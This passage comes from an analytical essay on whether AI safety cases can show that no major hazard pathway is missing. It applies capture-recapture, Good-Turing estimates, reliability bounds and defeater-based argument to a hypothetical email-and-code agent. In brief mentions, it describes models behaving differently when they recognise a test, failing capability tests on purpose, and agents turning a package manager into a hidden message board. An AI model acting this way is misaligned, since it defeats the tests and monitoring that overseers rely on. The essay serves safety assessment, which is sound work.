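The formula also assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. The second assumption is almost never true, and when it fails, the estimate can be far too low. Suppose the teams do work independently, and the agent has 100 hazards. Fifty are obvious, and each team finds 80% of them. The other fifty are obscure, and each team finds 10% of them. On average, each team lists 45 hazards and the lists share 32.5, so the estimated total is 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62. Together the teams have found 57 or 58, so they would conclude that about five are missing, when the true number is over 40.

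A blind spot shared by both teams is worse. If neither team can think of the weak login page, neither will list it, and the formula's estimate will be the same however many hazards of that kind exist.

Software engineers began using capture-recapture in 1992 to estimate how many faults their inspections had missed, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared estimates from several versions of the method with the actual number of defects in requirements documents. The versions tended to underestimate, and none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In *An Experimental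 Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam attribute underestimates to unmet assumptions and propose a correction based on past experience. An AI company could make such a correction only after it had records of what its earlier searches missed.

An estimate from overlapping lists can fail badly when the lists depend on one another, and nothing in the output shows that it has failed. Theodoro (2026) found this with incomplete computer logs in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*.

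The formula can also overestimate the total number of hazards. This happens if one team studies the agent's tools and the other studies the company's management, because their lists will overlap very little. Overestimating is safer than underestimating because it leads to more searching. But even an accurate count isn't an estimate of risk, because hazards differ so much in severity.

### Incidents that have happened only once

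A workshop list normally includes each hazard once, so it doesn't show how often each one occurs. An incident log does, and the Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses that information.

Suppose the company has logged 200 incidents and sorted them by type, and 12 of them are the only one of their type. The chance that the next incident will be of a new type is then about

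s / n = 12 / 200 = 6%,

where s is the number of one-off incidents and n is the total. To see why, imagine taking one incident at random out of the log and asking whether it would have been new to someone who had seen the other 199. For 12 of the 200 it would.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, a July 2026 paper, tests the estimate on artificial populations of software bugs, where the true answer is known. With a sample of 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true share of undiscovered bugs averaged 27.7%. At every sample size the average estimate was slightly too high, which is safer than being too low.

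Unlike capture-recapture, this method doesn't assume that all hazards are equally easy to find. It does need the recorded incidents to be a fair sample, and often they aren't. The paper points out that a bug report shows that somebody filed a defect, but not how many users ran into it. An AI company's log will also omit any type of incident that its monitoring can't detect.

The estimate also depends on how the company sorts its incidents. If it uses three broad types, probably no incident will be the only one of its type and the estimate will be 0%, whereas giving every incident its own type makes the estimate 100%. It would be better to choose a rule before counting, for example that two incidents belong to the same type if the same fix would have prevented both.

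### How often surprises arrive

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, suggests tracking surprises, which he defines as gaps in the requirements, such as a road situation that nobody designed for. Ordinary programming mistakes don't count, because the engineers already knew what the car should do.

The idea comes from software engineers, who for more than 40 years have used the rate of new bugs to judge when a program is ready to ship. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)*, a 2020 post on Koopman's blog, applies the same reasoning to cars. If testers find a surprise every hour, customers will probably find them as often at first. Hourly surprises after release are unlikely if testers have gone hundreds of thousands of hours without one.

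This works only if people actively look for surprises, which includes investigating near misses and odd behaviour that did no harm. One OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board in late May, weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. A company that kept a log of surprises would have recorded it then.

A low rate of surprises can also be hard to reduce further. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary worlds in which a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. Engineers in each world test for a billion miles and try to fix everything they find.

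| | 100 types of surprise | 100,000 types of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average miles between surprises of one type | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Types seen during testing | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Very many, if the fixes work | 1.01 million |

In the world with 100,000 types, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand fixes make the car only 1% better. Koopman calls this a heavy tail, meaning very many rare events that together make up much of the risk. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, another post from 2018, warns that in such cases, repeatedly driving, failing and fixing might never make the cars safe enough.

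Testing would produce about 1,000 surprises in both worlds, so the engineers can't tell from the total which world they are in. They can tell from the Good–Turing estimate. With 100 types, almost none of the surprises would be one-offs, so the estimate would be close to zero. With 100,000 types, about 990 of the 1,000 would be one-offs, so the estimate would be 99%. An AI company could do the same calculation on its own incident log in an afternoon.

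Koopman's more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, argues that self-driving car companies have already met this problem. They found too many rare situations to train for, and now rely on remote staff to help when a car can't handle one. Running more cars in more cities also produces more unexpected situations, even if the rate per mile stays the same. A general-purpose agent probably faces a heavier tail of rare situations than a car because its users can ask it for almost anything, though nobody seems to have published a measurement.

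### A worst case for N faults

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, take a different approach and calculate the highest failure rate that a program could still have after a period of use. A fault that causes failures at a rate λ has a probability of e^(−λt) of causing none during a time t. If engineers fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure, the fault's expected contribution to the failure rate after time t is

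λ × e^(−λt).

This is small for frequent faults, because engineers have almost certainly fixed them by then. It is also small for very rare faults, because they hardly ever cause a failure. The worst case lies between the two, at λ = 1/t, where the contribution is 1/(e × t). For N faults, therefore,

failure rate after time t ≤ N / (e × t), where e ≈ 2.718.

Suppose the agent has the 10 unseen hazards from the capture-recapture example, and the company treats each one as a fault. After a million sessions, the failure rate is at most 10 / (2.718 × 1,000,000), or about one failure in 272,000 sessions. The calculation uses only the number of faults, N, and the number of sessions, t, so it requires no data on past failures.

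Bishop and Bloomfield checked the bound on a set of experimental programs with 31 known faults, and most of the observed times between failures were longer than the bound predicted. They think the bound is too pessimistic by less than a factor of ten for most realistic software. However, that test used the true number of faults, and a company would have to estimate N. If it uses capture-recapture and the estimate is too low, the bound will be too low as well.

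The bound rests on three assumptions: fixing one fault doesn't affect the others, people keep using the software in the same way, and engineers correct each fault the first time it causes a failure. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that the bound often still holds in the long run when these assumptions are violated. For example, a bad repair only resets the operating time counted for one fault. If engineers need to see d failures before they can diagnose a fault, the bound is d times higher.

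For catastrophes, the bound requires far more years of use. Suppose only one unseen fault could cause an event with 1,000 deaths, and the limit is 10⁻⁷ a year. Getting under the limit with this bound takes 1 / (2.718 × 10⁻⁷) years, or about 3.7 million years of use. Running a million copies of the agent at once doesn't shorten this, because together they gain experience a million times faster but also have a million times as many chances to fail each year. The theory also assumes that engineers fix the fault after its first failure, which in this case would be the catastrophe.

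In *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, Bishop and Bloomfield (2002) extended the theory to programs that probably have no faults, where N is less than one. If there is a 1% chance that a dangerous fault exists, the program has at least a 99% chance of never failing because of it, however long people use it. This is the only result of the kind that a completeness claim needs, but it depends on knowing beforehand that a fault is unlikely. To meet the limit of 10⁻⁷ after a single year of use, the company would need N to be below about 3 in ten million, which means it would have to be almost certain that it had missed nothing.

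### When the argument itself may be wrong

Few arguments deserve that much confidence. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, write that engineers can rarely be certain that a claim about safety is true. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out what this means for very small risks. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

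P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

If a report calculates the risk of a catastrophe X as one in a billion, that figure is only P(X | A), the risk if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. This possibility adds one in a million to the risk, so the total is about a thousand times higher than the report's figure. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

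An error rate of one in a thousand may be too optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

They also describe Castle Bravo, a 1954 nuclear test whose designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The bomb yielded 15, because the designers' model left out one pathway, a reaction involving lithium-7 that turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The designers understood the physics well, and their calculation may have been correct for the reactions they had included.

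For the agent, a false completeness claim is one of the ways in which the argument could be unsound. Suppose a reviewer is 80% confident in claim 4, and thinks that if a major pathway is missing, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁵ a year. The total is

0.8 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.2 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶,

which is about 20 times the limit. Almost all of it comes from the second term. To get under the limit without becoming more confident in claim 4, the reviewer would need to believe that even a missing major pathway leads to catastrophe less than once in about four million years.

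One objection is that a flaw in the argument could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. This is correct for a moderate risk, but a calculated risk of one in a billion has far more room to rise than to fall. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so the method would forbid everything, including dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody has a plausible mechanism by which dropping a pencil would end the world, and that holding on to it seems just as likely to do so. A frontier AI model is different because plausible routes to disaster are easy to describe.

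The hardest input to estimate is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it, and the 10⁻⁵ above is only an illustration. The formula is still useful because a reviewer who applies it has to choose a value and defend it, whereas reporting only the total of 6 × 10⁻⁸ amounts to setting that value to zero.

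A second argument can reduce the problem if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Ord and colleagues cite a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would create a black hole. The analysis argued that any black hole would evaporate. If that was wrong, black holes that didn't evaporate probably couldn't lose their electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If that was wrong too, observations of old stars showed that a black hole could grow only very slowly. If two independent arguments each have a 20% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 4%. If the same team wrote both from the same list of hazards, that chance could be close to 20%.

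### Why frontier AI is a hard case for statistics

Every method based on past events assumes that the future will resemble them, but a catastrophe may have no precedent. Koopman compares this to studying a lottery by buying a million tickets. The sample would probably not include the grand prize, which is the result that matters most. Similarly, a company might learn a lot about misdirected emails from 200 minor incidents but nothing about mass casualties.

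A new model also makes old data less relevant. If version 8 of the agent replaces version 7, the company can't assume that a million incident-free sessions with version 7 count towards t in Bishop and Bloomfield's bound. A new use has a similar effect even if the model stays the same. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, show how to adjust a test result when customers' mix of uses differs from the testers'. This helps if hospitals send twice as many emails as expected, but not if a customer connects the agent to something that nobody tested.

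Attackers are the biggest problem for these statistics because they choose their cases. Suppose an unusual sequence of commands makes the agent reveal a password, and ordinary users stumble on it once in 100 million sessions. The surprise rate would be very low, but an attacker who works out the sequence can use it in every session from then on. The attacker will also avoid the routes that the company has already fixed.

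The model itself would cause the same problem if it behaved differently when it recognised a test. A company could then run ten million test sessions, record no surprises, and learn only how the model behaves when it knows it is being tested.

### What AI risk models leave out

Jackson and colleagues, whose workshop paper the non-profit SaferAI published in September 2026, compare two leading ways of putting numbers on AI risk.

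The scenario-based method starts with a few representative scenarios, such as a criminal group attacking a bank. Analysts estimate how often people attempt the attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. They then use test scores and expert judgement to estimate how much an AI model would change each number. For example, 20 attempts a year with a 5% success rate and $10 million in damage per success come to $10 million a year. If the model doubles the success rate, it adds another $10 million a year.

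The other method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. It represents defences as well as attacks, and can estimate whether a risk has crossed a set threshold. But standard networks can't contain loops, so they have trouble representing attackers who respond to the defences.

As Jackson and colleagues describe them, neither method includes a term for scenarios that nobody has modelled. Researchers also can't check the totals against past events, as insurers do with flood models, because these catastrophes haven't happened and records of near misses are poor. Some researchers fill gaps in the data by asking language models to act as experts. Jackson and colleagues think this deserves study but warn that it is circular, because the systems making the estimates are of the same kind as the systems being assessed.

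They recommend building several models with different assumptions and comparing the results. Agreement between the models would be a good reason to trust their numbers for the scenarios they include but, like agreement between teams of analysts, only a weak reason to think that no scenario is missing.

Jackson and colleagues' research priorities include ways to assess how much of the range of possible risks a risk model covers, and to decide whether its result is a lower bound, a central estimate or an upper bound. Developers can start labelling their numbers before that research is done. If the agent's company wrote "lower bound, listed hazards only" next to its 6 × 10⁻⁸, a board member would be much less likely to mistake it for the total risk.

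### Which estimates could support a completeness claim?

A bad result from one of these methods is easier to trust than a good one. Suppose the two teams' lists of 40 and 30 hazards had shared only five. The formula would give a total of 240, and even if careless matching had doubled that figure, the company could not justifiably claim that its list was complete. A large share of one-off incidents, or a steady flow of surprises, should also rule out that claim. But a company could see few surprises and a large overlap either because its list was complete or because its teams and monitors had the same blind spots.

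Good results can support a narrower claim about frequent, visible harms. Suppose one version of the agent has sent ten million emails for similar customers, and the company has checked a random sample by hand and found that almost none of the misdirected emails had an unlisted cause. The company could then reasonably say that unlisted causes account for only a small share of misdirected emails. It would need new evidence after a major update.

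Counting can't take a company nearly that far for catastrophes. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound and the formula from Ord and colleagues produce the kind of upper limit that a safety case needs, but only if someone can justify the inputs. Better hazard searches might lower the chance of a missing major pathway from 20% to 10%, which would only halve the second term in the calculation for the agent. The company may be able to do more to reduce the other input, the chance of catastrophe if a pathway is missing, because it can limit what the agent can damage without knowing how the damage would happen.

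## What argument could justify the claim that no major pathway is missing?

The company with the email-and-code agent can't establish claim 4 by counting, so it needs an argument. It might argue that its team followed a sound process, that different teams and methods agreed, that its way of dividing up the system leaves no gap, or that determined critics found nothing to add. These arguments all sound reasonable, and a reviewer needs a way to judge how well each one supports the claim.

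Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. One measure they use, named after I. J. Good, is

support = log( P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ),

where C is the claim and E is the evidence. If E is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and E gives the claim no support.

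Bloomfield and colleagues don't insist on numbers, but a numerical example shows how strong the evidence for claim 4 must be. Suppose a reviewer is 80% confident in the claim and wants to reach the 99.3% confidence that each part of the cyber-misuse case needed. The reviewer then needs evidence about 35 times as likely if the list is complete as if it isn't.

### Process and agreement

The company would produce attendance lists, worksheets and the analysts' qualifications to show that it followed a sound process. *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) describes a pattern by Richard Hawkins and colleagues that relies on evidence of this kind. A team attaches a second argument to each important step of its safety case to explain why readers should trust that step. In this argument, the team claims that the step has credible support, that the team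 has identified the gaps in that support, and that the remaining gaps are acceptable. The team supports the second claim by describing how it looked for gaps.

A careful team would produce much the same worksheets whether or not it had missed a major pathway, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the worksheets are weak evidence that nothing is missing. A process becomes strong evidence only when it has a track record. Barrett and colleagues point to standards for car electronics and aircraft software, which define how much rigour a given level of risk requires. A manufacturer can cite compliance with such a standard instead of estimating its own chance of error. In 2025 they knew of no equivalent for frontier AI, which left each developer to decide how much work was enough. A reviewer should still ask for the records, because a skipped step would count heavily against claim 4.

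Agreement between teams can be much better evidence. Suppose three new teams search for hazards independently and find nothing major to add to the company's list. If each team has a 70% chance of catching a missing major pathway, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or 2.7%. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.027, or about 37, which is just enough.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the missing pathway lies in a blind spot that every team shares. The chance that they all miss it is then at least 20%, so the ratio can't rise above 5, even with a hundred teams. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same problem with backup components in engineering. Using components of different designs probably makes a system safer, but it is very hard to show by how much, because nobody can assume that the components fail independently.

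How the teams differ matters more than how many there are. Graydon retells an example from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, in which Karl von Frisch tested whether bees can tell colours apart by placing sugar on blue card and watching whether they came back to it. Repeating the trial couldn't show that the bees were following the colour and not the smell, but changing the smell could. Similarly, a fourth HAZOP by AI engineers would repeat the first three, whereas a search by hospital administrators would test whether the list depends on who wrote it.

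A second argument can even lower confidence in a claim. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) reports a mathematical result by Littlewood and Wright that two different arguments for one claim need not justify more confidence than either does alone, and can justify less if the second casts doubt on part of the first. For example, an STPA might add no major pathway to the agent's list but show that the HAZOP team's drawing left out the engineers who update the model. The reviewer would then have a new reason to distrust the HAZOP.

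### A division with no gaps

Instead of relying on the searchers, the company could try to show that its list covers every possible pathway. Bloomfield and colleagues want any argument that splits a claim into parts to include a side-claim that the split covers every case. For example, a system might have two redundant subsystems, A and B, either of which can keep it safe. An engineer might consider only the cases where A or B works alone. Logic is enough to identify the missing case, in which both work, and that case matters because they might interfere with each other.

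In another, harder example of theirs, an electrician installs a light and argues that it is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK. A reviewer asks whether the light might fail next week. The electrician's list of parts is complete, but it doesn't address this doubt because the electrician hadn't divided the claim by time. The company's first table of tools and failures omitted the weak login page in the same way, since the table had no place for the number of customers.

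Dividing pathways by a condition that every one of them must meet gives a much stronger argument. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the unfounded fear that a civil nuclear reactor could explode like an atomic bomb. The core doesn't contain enough fissile material for that, which rules out every sequence of events leading to such an explosion, including those nobody has imagined.

The company could try something similar with the ways the agent can affect the world. Every pathway to harm has to pass through an email the agent sends, code it edits or runs, or words that somebody reads. Engineers can compare this list with the agent's permissions, so the claim that the list is complete is far easier to support than claim 4.

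The list of exits can still be incomplete. Nobody had counted the package manager that OpenAI's models turned into a message board. More importantly, listing the exits doesn't limit what happens after an output leaves. The weak login page leaves through "code it edits", which is on the list. A nuclear explosion can't happen without enough fissile material, whatever the operators do next, but a piece of code can lead to harm in countless ways.

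### Critics who find nothing

If the company relies on one group of critics, a clean result from them reaches the ratio of 35 only if they would catch a missing major pathway about 97% of the time. To do that, they would need time, full access and something to gain from embarrassing the company. Barrett and colleagues think developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems, so they want outsiders whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the safety case. This goes further than OpenAI's dissent report, which is written by a colleague rather than an outsider.

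The company could measure the catch rate by secretly deleting 20 entries from the hazard list before giving it to the critics, then counting how many they restore. If they restore 18, their catch rate is 90% for hazards of that kind. Their rate for an unfamiliar pathway is likely to be lower, because someone had already thought of all 20 deleted hazards and some were probably in published papers. The test is therefore more useful for identifying bad critics than for confirming that critics are good.

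Like OpenAI's dissenters, these critics might check the written argument without looking for missing harms. The company should therefore ask them for two reports, one on errors in the argument and one on harms it omits.

### Removing doubts one at a time

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of a safety case. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University made defeaters the basis of a method now known as eliminative argumentation, which draws on an idea Francis Bacon published in 1620. Their paper *Eliminative Induction* explains that confidence in a claim should grow only as people identify reasons to doubt it and remove them. On this view, a successful test is evidence only if someone can say which doubt it removes.

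They distinguish three kinds of defeater. Suppose the company claims that the agent never emails files to strangers, because an approval step checks every new address.

- A **rebutting** defeater contradicts the claim. For example, a stranger received a file last Tuesday.
- An **undermining** defeater attacks the evidence. The test log might come from an older version of the approval step.
- An **undercutting** defeater attacks the inference. The approval step might check every address, while the agent puts the file in a public folder.

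Goodenough and colleagues apply the method to the keypad of a medical device. They list three design errors that could make a user enter a wrong value: two keys pressed at once, ambiguous markings, and one press that registers twice. Their diagram also includes a rule usually left unstated, that removing all *identified* design errors is enough. Next to it they write an undercutting defeater, that the team may not have identified all the relevant errors. This is the keypad's version of claim 4. Stating this doubt is better than omitting it, but they then turn to the ambiguous markings and don't show how a team could remove the doubt.

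For the markings, they identify six specific doubts and remove four. For example, an expert review found no ambiguities, which raises the doubt that the review was deficient. They remove that doubt on the grounds that the reviewers followed accepted practice, which is the process argument again. The two remaining doubts are that the users in the trials were atypical and that the trial conditions were atypical. They write the result as 4|6, read "four out of six", and warn that it is neither a fraction nor a probability.

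The score is a poor guide to completeness because it counts only the doubts a team has thought of. If a lazy team thinks of three doubts about claim 4 and removes them all, it scores 3|3, which counts as total confidence. A diligent team that thinks of 21 and can't remove the last scores 20|21. Goodenough and colleagues advise readers to concentrate on the doubts that remain, but that doesn't help readers find what the lazy team missed, because it has no doubts remaining.

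Graydon's main objection is that the score gives every defeater equal weight. In one of his examples, software testers may have tested the wrong version, or random memory errors may have corrupted their report. The first doubt is serious and the second is almost absurd, but removing either improves the score by one. Graydon found no published evidence that such differences in seriousness are small enough to ignore in practice.

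A developer could take advantage of this by raising trivial doubts just to dismiss them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns against such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording the reason for every dismissal and the assumptions behind it. If the company records that it dismissed a doubt because only accountants use the agent, a reviewer can reopen it when the first hospital signs up.

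### Doubts that nobody has raised

Goodenough and colleagues express a typical safety argument as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where R, S and T are defeaters. The list is left open because nobody ever knows the whole set of exceptions. In a footnote to the 2012 report, they compare this with hazard analysis and conclude that a team can only look for as many defeaters as is reasonable and practicable. In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) describes an eliminative argument as one that identifies all sources of doubt, but this is best read as an ideal.

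John Rushby and Robin Bloomfield introduced a stricter form of safety case in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). It combines deductive reasoning with a systematic search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. It also requires the argument to be indefeasible, a term from the theory of knowledge. This means the team must be confident that the conclusion is true and that no overlooked or unresolved doubt could change its mind.

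Although "overlooked" seems to cover doubts that nobody has raised, people still have to judge whether an argument meets the standard. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the test as being unable to conceive of new information that would change the judgment. A team that has never thought of the weak login page can't conceive of it as a defeater, so it could sincerely declare claim 4 indefeasible.

The software for Assurance 2.0 has the same limit. It treats every step of an argument as sound until somebody attaches a defeater, so a doubt that nobody has raised has no effect on the result. Bloomfield and colleagues allow for less than full confidence even in an indefeasible argument, because the judgment may rest on a hazard analysis, "which can never be declared perfect". They also compare a defeater in an argument to a hazard in a system, and asking whether a list of defeaters is complete raises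 the same kind of question as asking whether a list of hazards is. They leave the search for defeaters to a separate document.

Still, Assurance 2.0 handles vague doubts better than most methods. A reviewer can attach a defeater that reads only "I think there's something missing here", and the conclusion then counts as unsupported until the team deals with it. If the doubt is attached to claim 4, the team will find it almost impossible to refute, because any search could have missed something. The team can instead accept the doubt as a residual risk, but must then justify in writing why its likelihood and impact are tolerable. This doesn't identify any missing pathway, but it does require the company to assess the remaining risk and take responsibility for accepting it.

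Language models might find some doubts that people haven't raised. *CoDefeater* (2024) examines in two case studies how well they identify such doubts, known as defeaters. As with lists of hazards, useful suggestions wouldn't show that the model had found every defeater.

### A completeness argument for the agent

Combining the four candidate arguments, the company might write:

- **Claim 4:** As of 1 March, this case omits no major pathway by which version 8 of the agent, counting all its copies and customers, could cause an event with 1,000 deaths.
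  - 4a: The agent can affect the world only through emails it sends, code it edits or runs, and words that people read.
  - 4b: For each of these exits, the team used HAZOP and STPA to look for harm at one customer and across all customers, and listed every major pathway it found.
  - 4c: Three outside teams from different professions searched again and found no other major pathway.
  - 4d: Paid critics with full access found none either. In a test, they had restored 18 of 20 entries that the company secretly deleted.
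  - Side-claim 4e: Searches this thorough would have found any major pathway that exists.

With 4e, the argument is deductive, as Rushby requires. Without it, the other four claims only suggest the conclusion. The company can support 4a to 4d with documents, so most of the doubt ends up in 4e. A critic would probably start with these defeaters:

| Defeater | Reply | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has an exit that nobody counted | Engineers block every connection that isn't on the list, and testers try to get around the block | Undiscovered flaws in the block |
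| The outside teams share the company's blind spots | One team consists of hospital and power-grid staff who have never worked on AI | Pathways that only someone with both kinds of knowledge would see |
| The deleted entries were easier to find than a new pathway would be | The company also tests the critics on unpublished incidents that surprised its own staff | Pathways unlike any past incident |
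| A customer connects the agent to something new | The claim lapses whenever the agent's tools change | Customers who don't tell the company |
| Something is missing, but nobody can say what | None | All of it |

Barrett and colleagues suggest prioritizing defeaters by how much each would reduce confidence, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to prove correct, and how much work it would take to resolve. The new connection should come near the top, because customers often add tools and the company can easily detect many of the changes. The last defeater would weaken the argument most, but no amount of work can resolve it.

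Suppose 4a to 4c leave a reviewer 80% confident in claim 4. If the critics catch 90% of missing major pathways, their clean result raises this to about 98%. If they catch only half of the unfamiliar ones, it rises to 89%. In the earlier illustration, a missing pathway leads to catastrophe with a probability of 10⁻⁵ a year. The total risk would then fall from about 20 times the company's limit to about three times in the first case and about 12 times in the second. That is a large reduction from using a few outside teams, but the agent still fails the company's test.

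The reviewer's percentages can also be challenged. To make such judgments easier to reproduce, Barrett and colleagues had language models play the experts in a Delphi exercise, in which panel members give estimates and revise them after seeing one another's. This also makes the reasoning easier to inspect. For 4e, however, a panel built on one model could have the same blind spot every time.

### Do safety cases make developers less careful?

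Some critics think the company shouldn't write a safety case at all. Nancy Leveson, the engineer behind STPA, argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already believes. An engineer whose job is to show that the agent is safe will look for reasons to think it is. Claim 4 is especially vulnerable because the evidence for it consists largely of searches that found nothing, and a tired team can get that result by searching less thoroughly.

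Defenders of safety cases mostly accept this diagnosis. Bloomfield and Rushby call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards in assurance, and recommend counter-cases, which argue that the system is unsafe. The software company BlackBerry QNX uses confirmation bias deliberately. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the company's engineers have to argue that their own system is unsafe, record every doubt and then try to eliminate the doubts. This is a sensible response to Leveson, though the evidence that it works is the company's own account. It also changes only what the engineers are trying to prove, so they can still miss hazards that none of them thinks of.

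Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to safety cases for frontier AI in particular. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks they have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case should itself bring together evidence about risk throughout development, so the dispute is partly about what counts as a safety case. Greenblatt's worry is reasonable if a company writes the safety case after deciding to release a model. But evidence about weapons, cyberattacks and unauthorised actions doesn't reveal that a fourth hazard is missing, and someone has to claim that the list is complete before others can challenge that claim.

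Feakins and colleagues make their comparison with aircraft engines because they think AI safety cases rely too much on tests of the finished model. In other industries, engineers start identifying hazards before they build anything, keep a log of them and continue until the system goes out of service. Without this work, the safety case risks becoming "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision someone has already made. OpenAI's guidelines for training, published six months later, move some of this work to an earlier stage.

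Feakins and colleagues give an example that bears directly on completeness, the UK AI Security Institute's template for hacking risk. The template splits its main claim in two. One part covers conventional cyberattacks, and the other states that the AI system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". They object that the template supports the second part with evidence but no argument. Because that part is the catch-all category, it was where the template most needed to include an explanation of why the evidence was enough.

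Their own illustration has a similar gap. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and they describe supporting it by examining two identified hazardous events, deceptive alignment and help with weapons. They chose the two as examples and never call them a full list, but a developer who copied the diagram would repeat the mistake Rushby found in the manual's three-hazard control system.

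The best defence of the form is that other people can challenge an explicit argument. Ibrahim Habli (one of Feakins's co-authors) and others at the University of York have proposed the BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded), in which the safety case covers the whole system in its setting. A developer who followed it would have to describe that setting, and a reviewer could then object that the description left out hospitals. Barrett and colleagues make a related argument for assessing confidence. They found credible numbers very hard to obtain, but concluded that trying to produce them leads to better safety cases because the team has to examine each doubt. They worked on one fragment of one case and had no comparison group, so their conclusion is more an informed opinion than a finding.

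Writing a safety argument down can help reviewers find a missing pathway, but it doesn't ensure that they check it carefully. METR could point out a missing pathway in Anthropic's argument about automated research because Anthropic had written the argument down. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft was also written down, but the people responsible for checking it hadn't read the contractor's reports carefully.

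An AI company could compare the two approaches with the kind of test suggested earlier for language models, in which analysts see the design documents but not the incidents that followed. One team would write a safety case with defeaters, and the other would spend the same number of hours collecting evidence and listing its concerns. If the first team anticipated fewer of the incidents, or was more confident that it had anticipated them all, Leveson and Greenblatt's argument would be much stronger.

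## What can be done if the list cannot be shown to be complete?

After paid critics had found nothing to add, the email-and-code agent's estimated risk was still about three times the company's limit, and most of that risk came from pathways missing from the list. The company could keep searching for pathways. It could also rely less on the list by using arguments and safeguards that apply to a pathway whether or not anyone has described it.

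### Arguing that the model can't

In an inability argument, a developer claims that its model lacks a skill that the harm requires:

every pathway in class K needs skill S, and the model lacks S, *imply* no pathway in class K is open.

A developer can rule out a whole class of harm without listing every pathway to it if all the pathways require a capability that the model lacks. For example, every attack on a well-defended company might require finding software flaws that nobody has reported. The low concentration of fissile uranium in a power reactor's fuel rules out a bomb-like explosion in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute's template for hacking risk uses similar reasoning.

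Nobody knows what an attack requires as firmly as physicists know how concentrated the uranium in a bomb has to be. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer doubt that every harm has a minimal set of required skills. The paper is part of a series giving authors' own views from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI. Their example is an engineered pathogen, which a model might help someone make through deep practical knowledge of biology, an ability to learn any skill, or very good planning and delegation. There may also be a fourth ability that would help. Even for the three listed, if a reviewer is 95% sure that the model lacks each one, and the doubts are independent, the reviewer should be only about 86% sure that it lacks all three.

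The claim that the model lacks S depends on tests, and Collman and colleagues point out that a test gives only a lower bound on ability. Users may later draw out more ability with better tools or further training, and a capable model might fail a test on purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic (80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*), offers a partial answer in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). He proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests of a capability that a developer could, in principle, run and use for key decisions. In one, the model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Such a test is expensive, so a team would also design cheaper tests of skills that anyone would need to pass it. A model that fails the cheaper tests should also fail the limit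 eval. This makes the reasoning easier to check, but someone still has to judge correctly which skills are prerequisites.

Inability arguments also stop holding once models become capable enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. So OpenAI can no longer rule out unlisted cyberattacks on the grounds that Astra isn't good enough at hacking.

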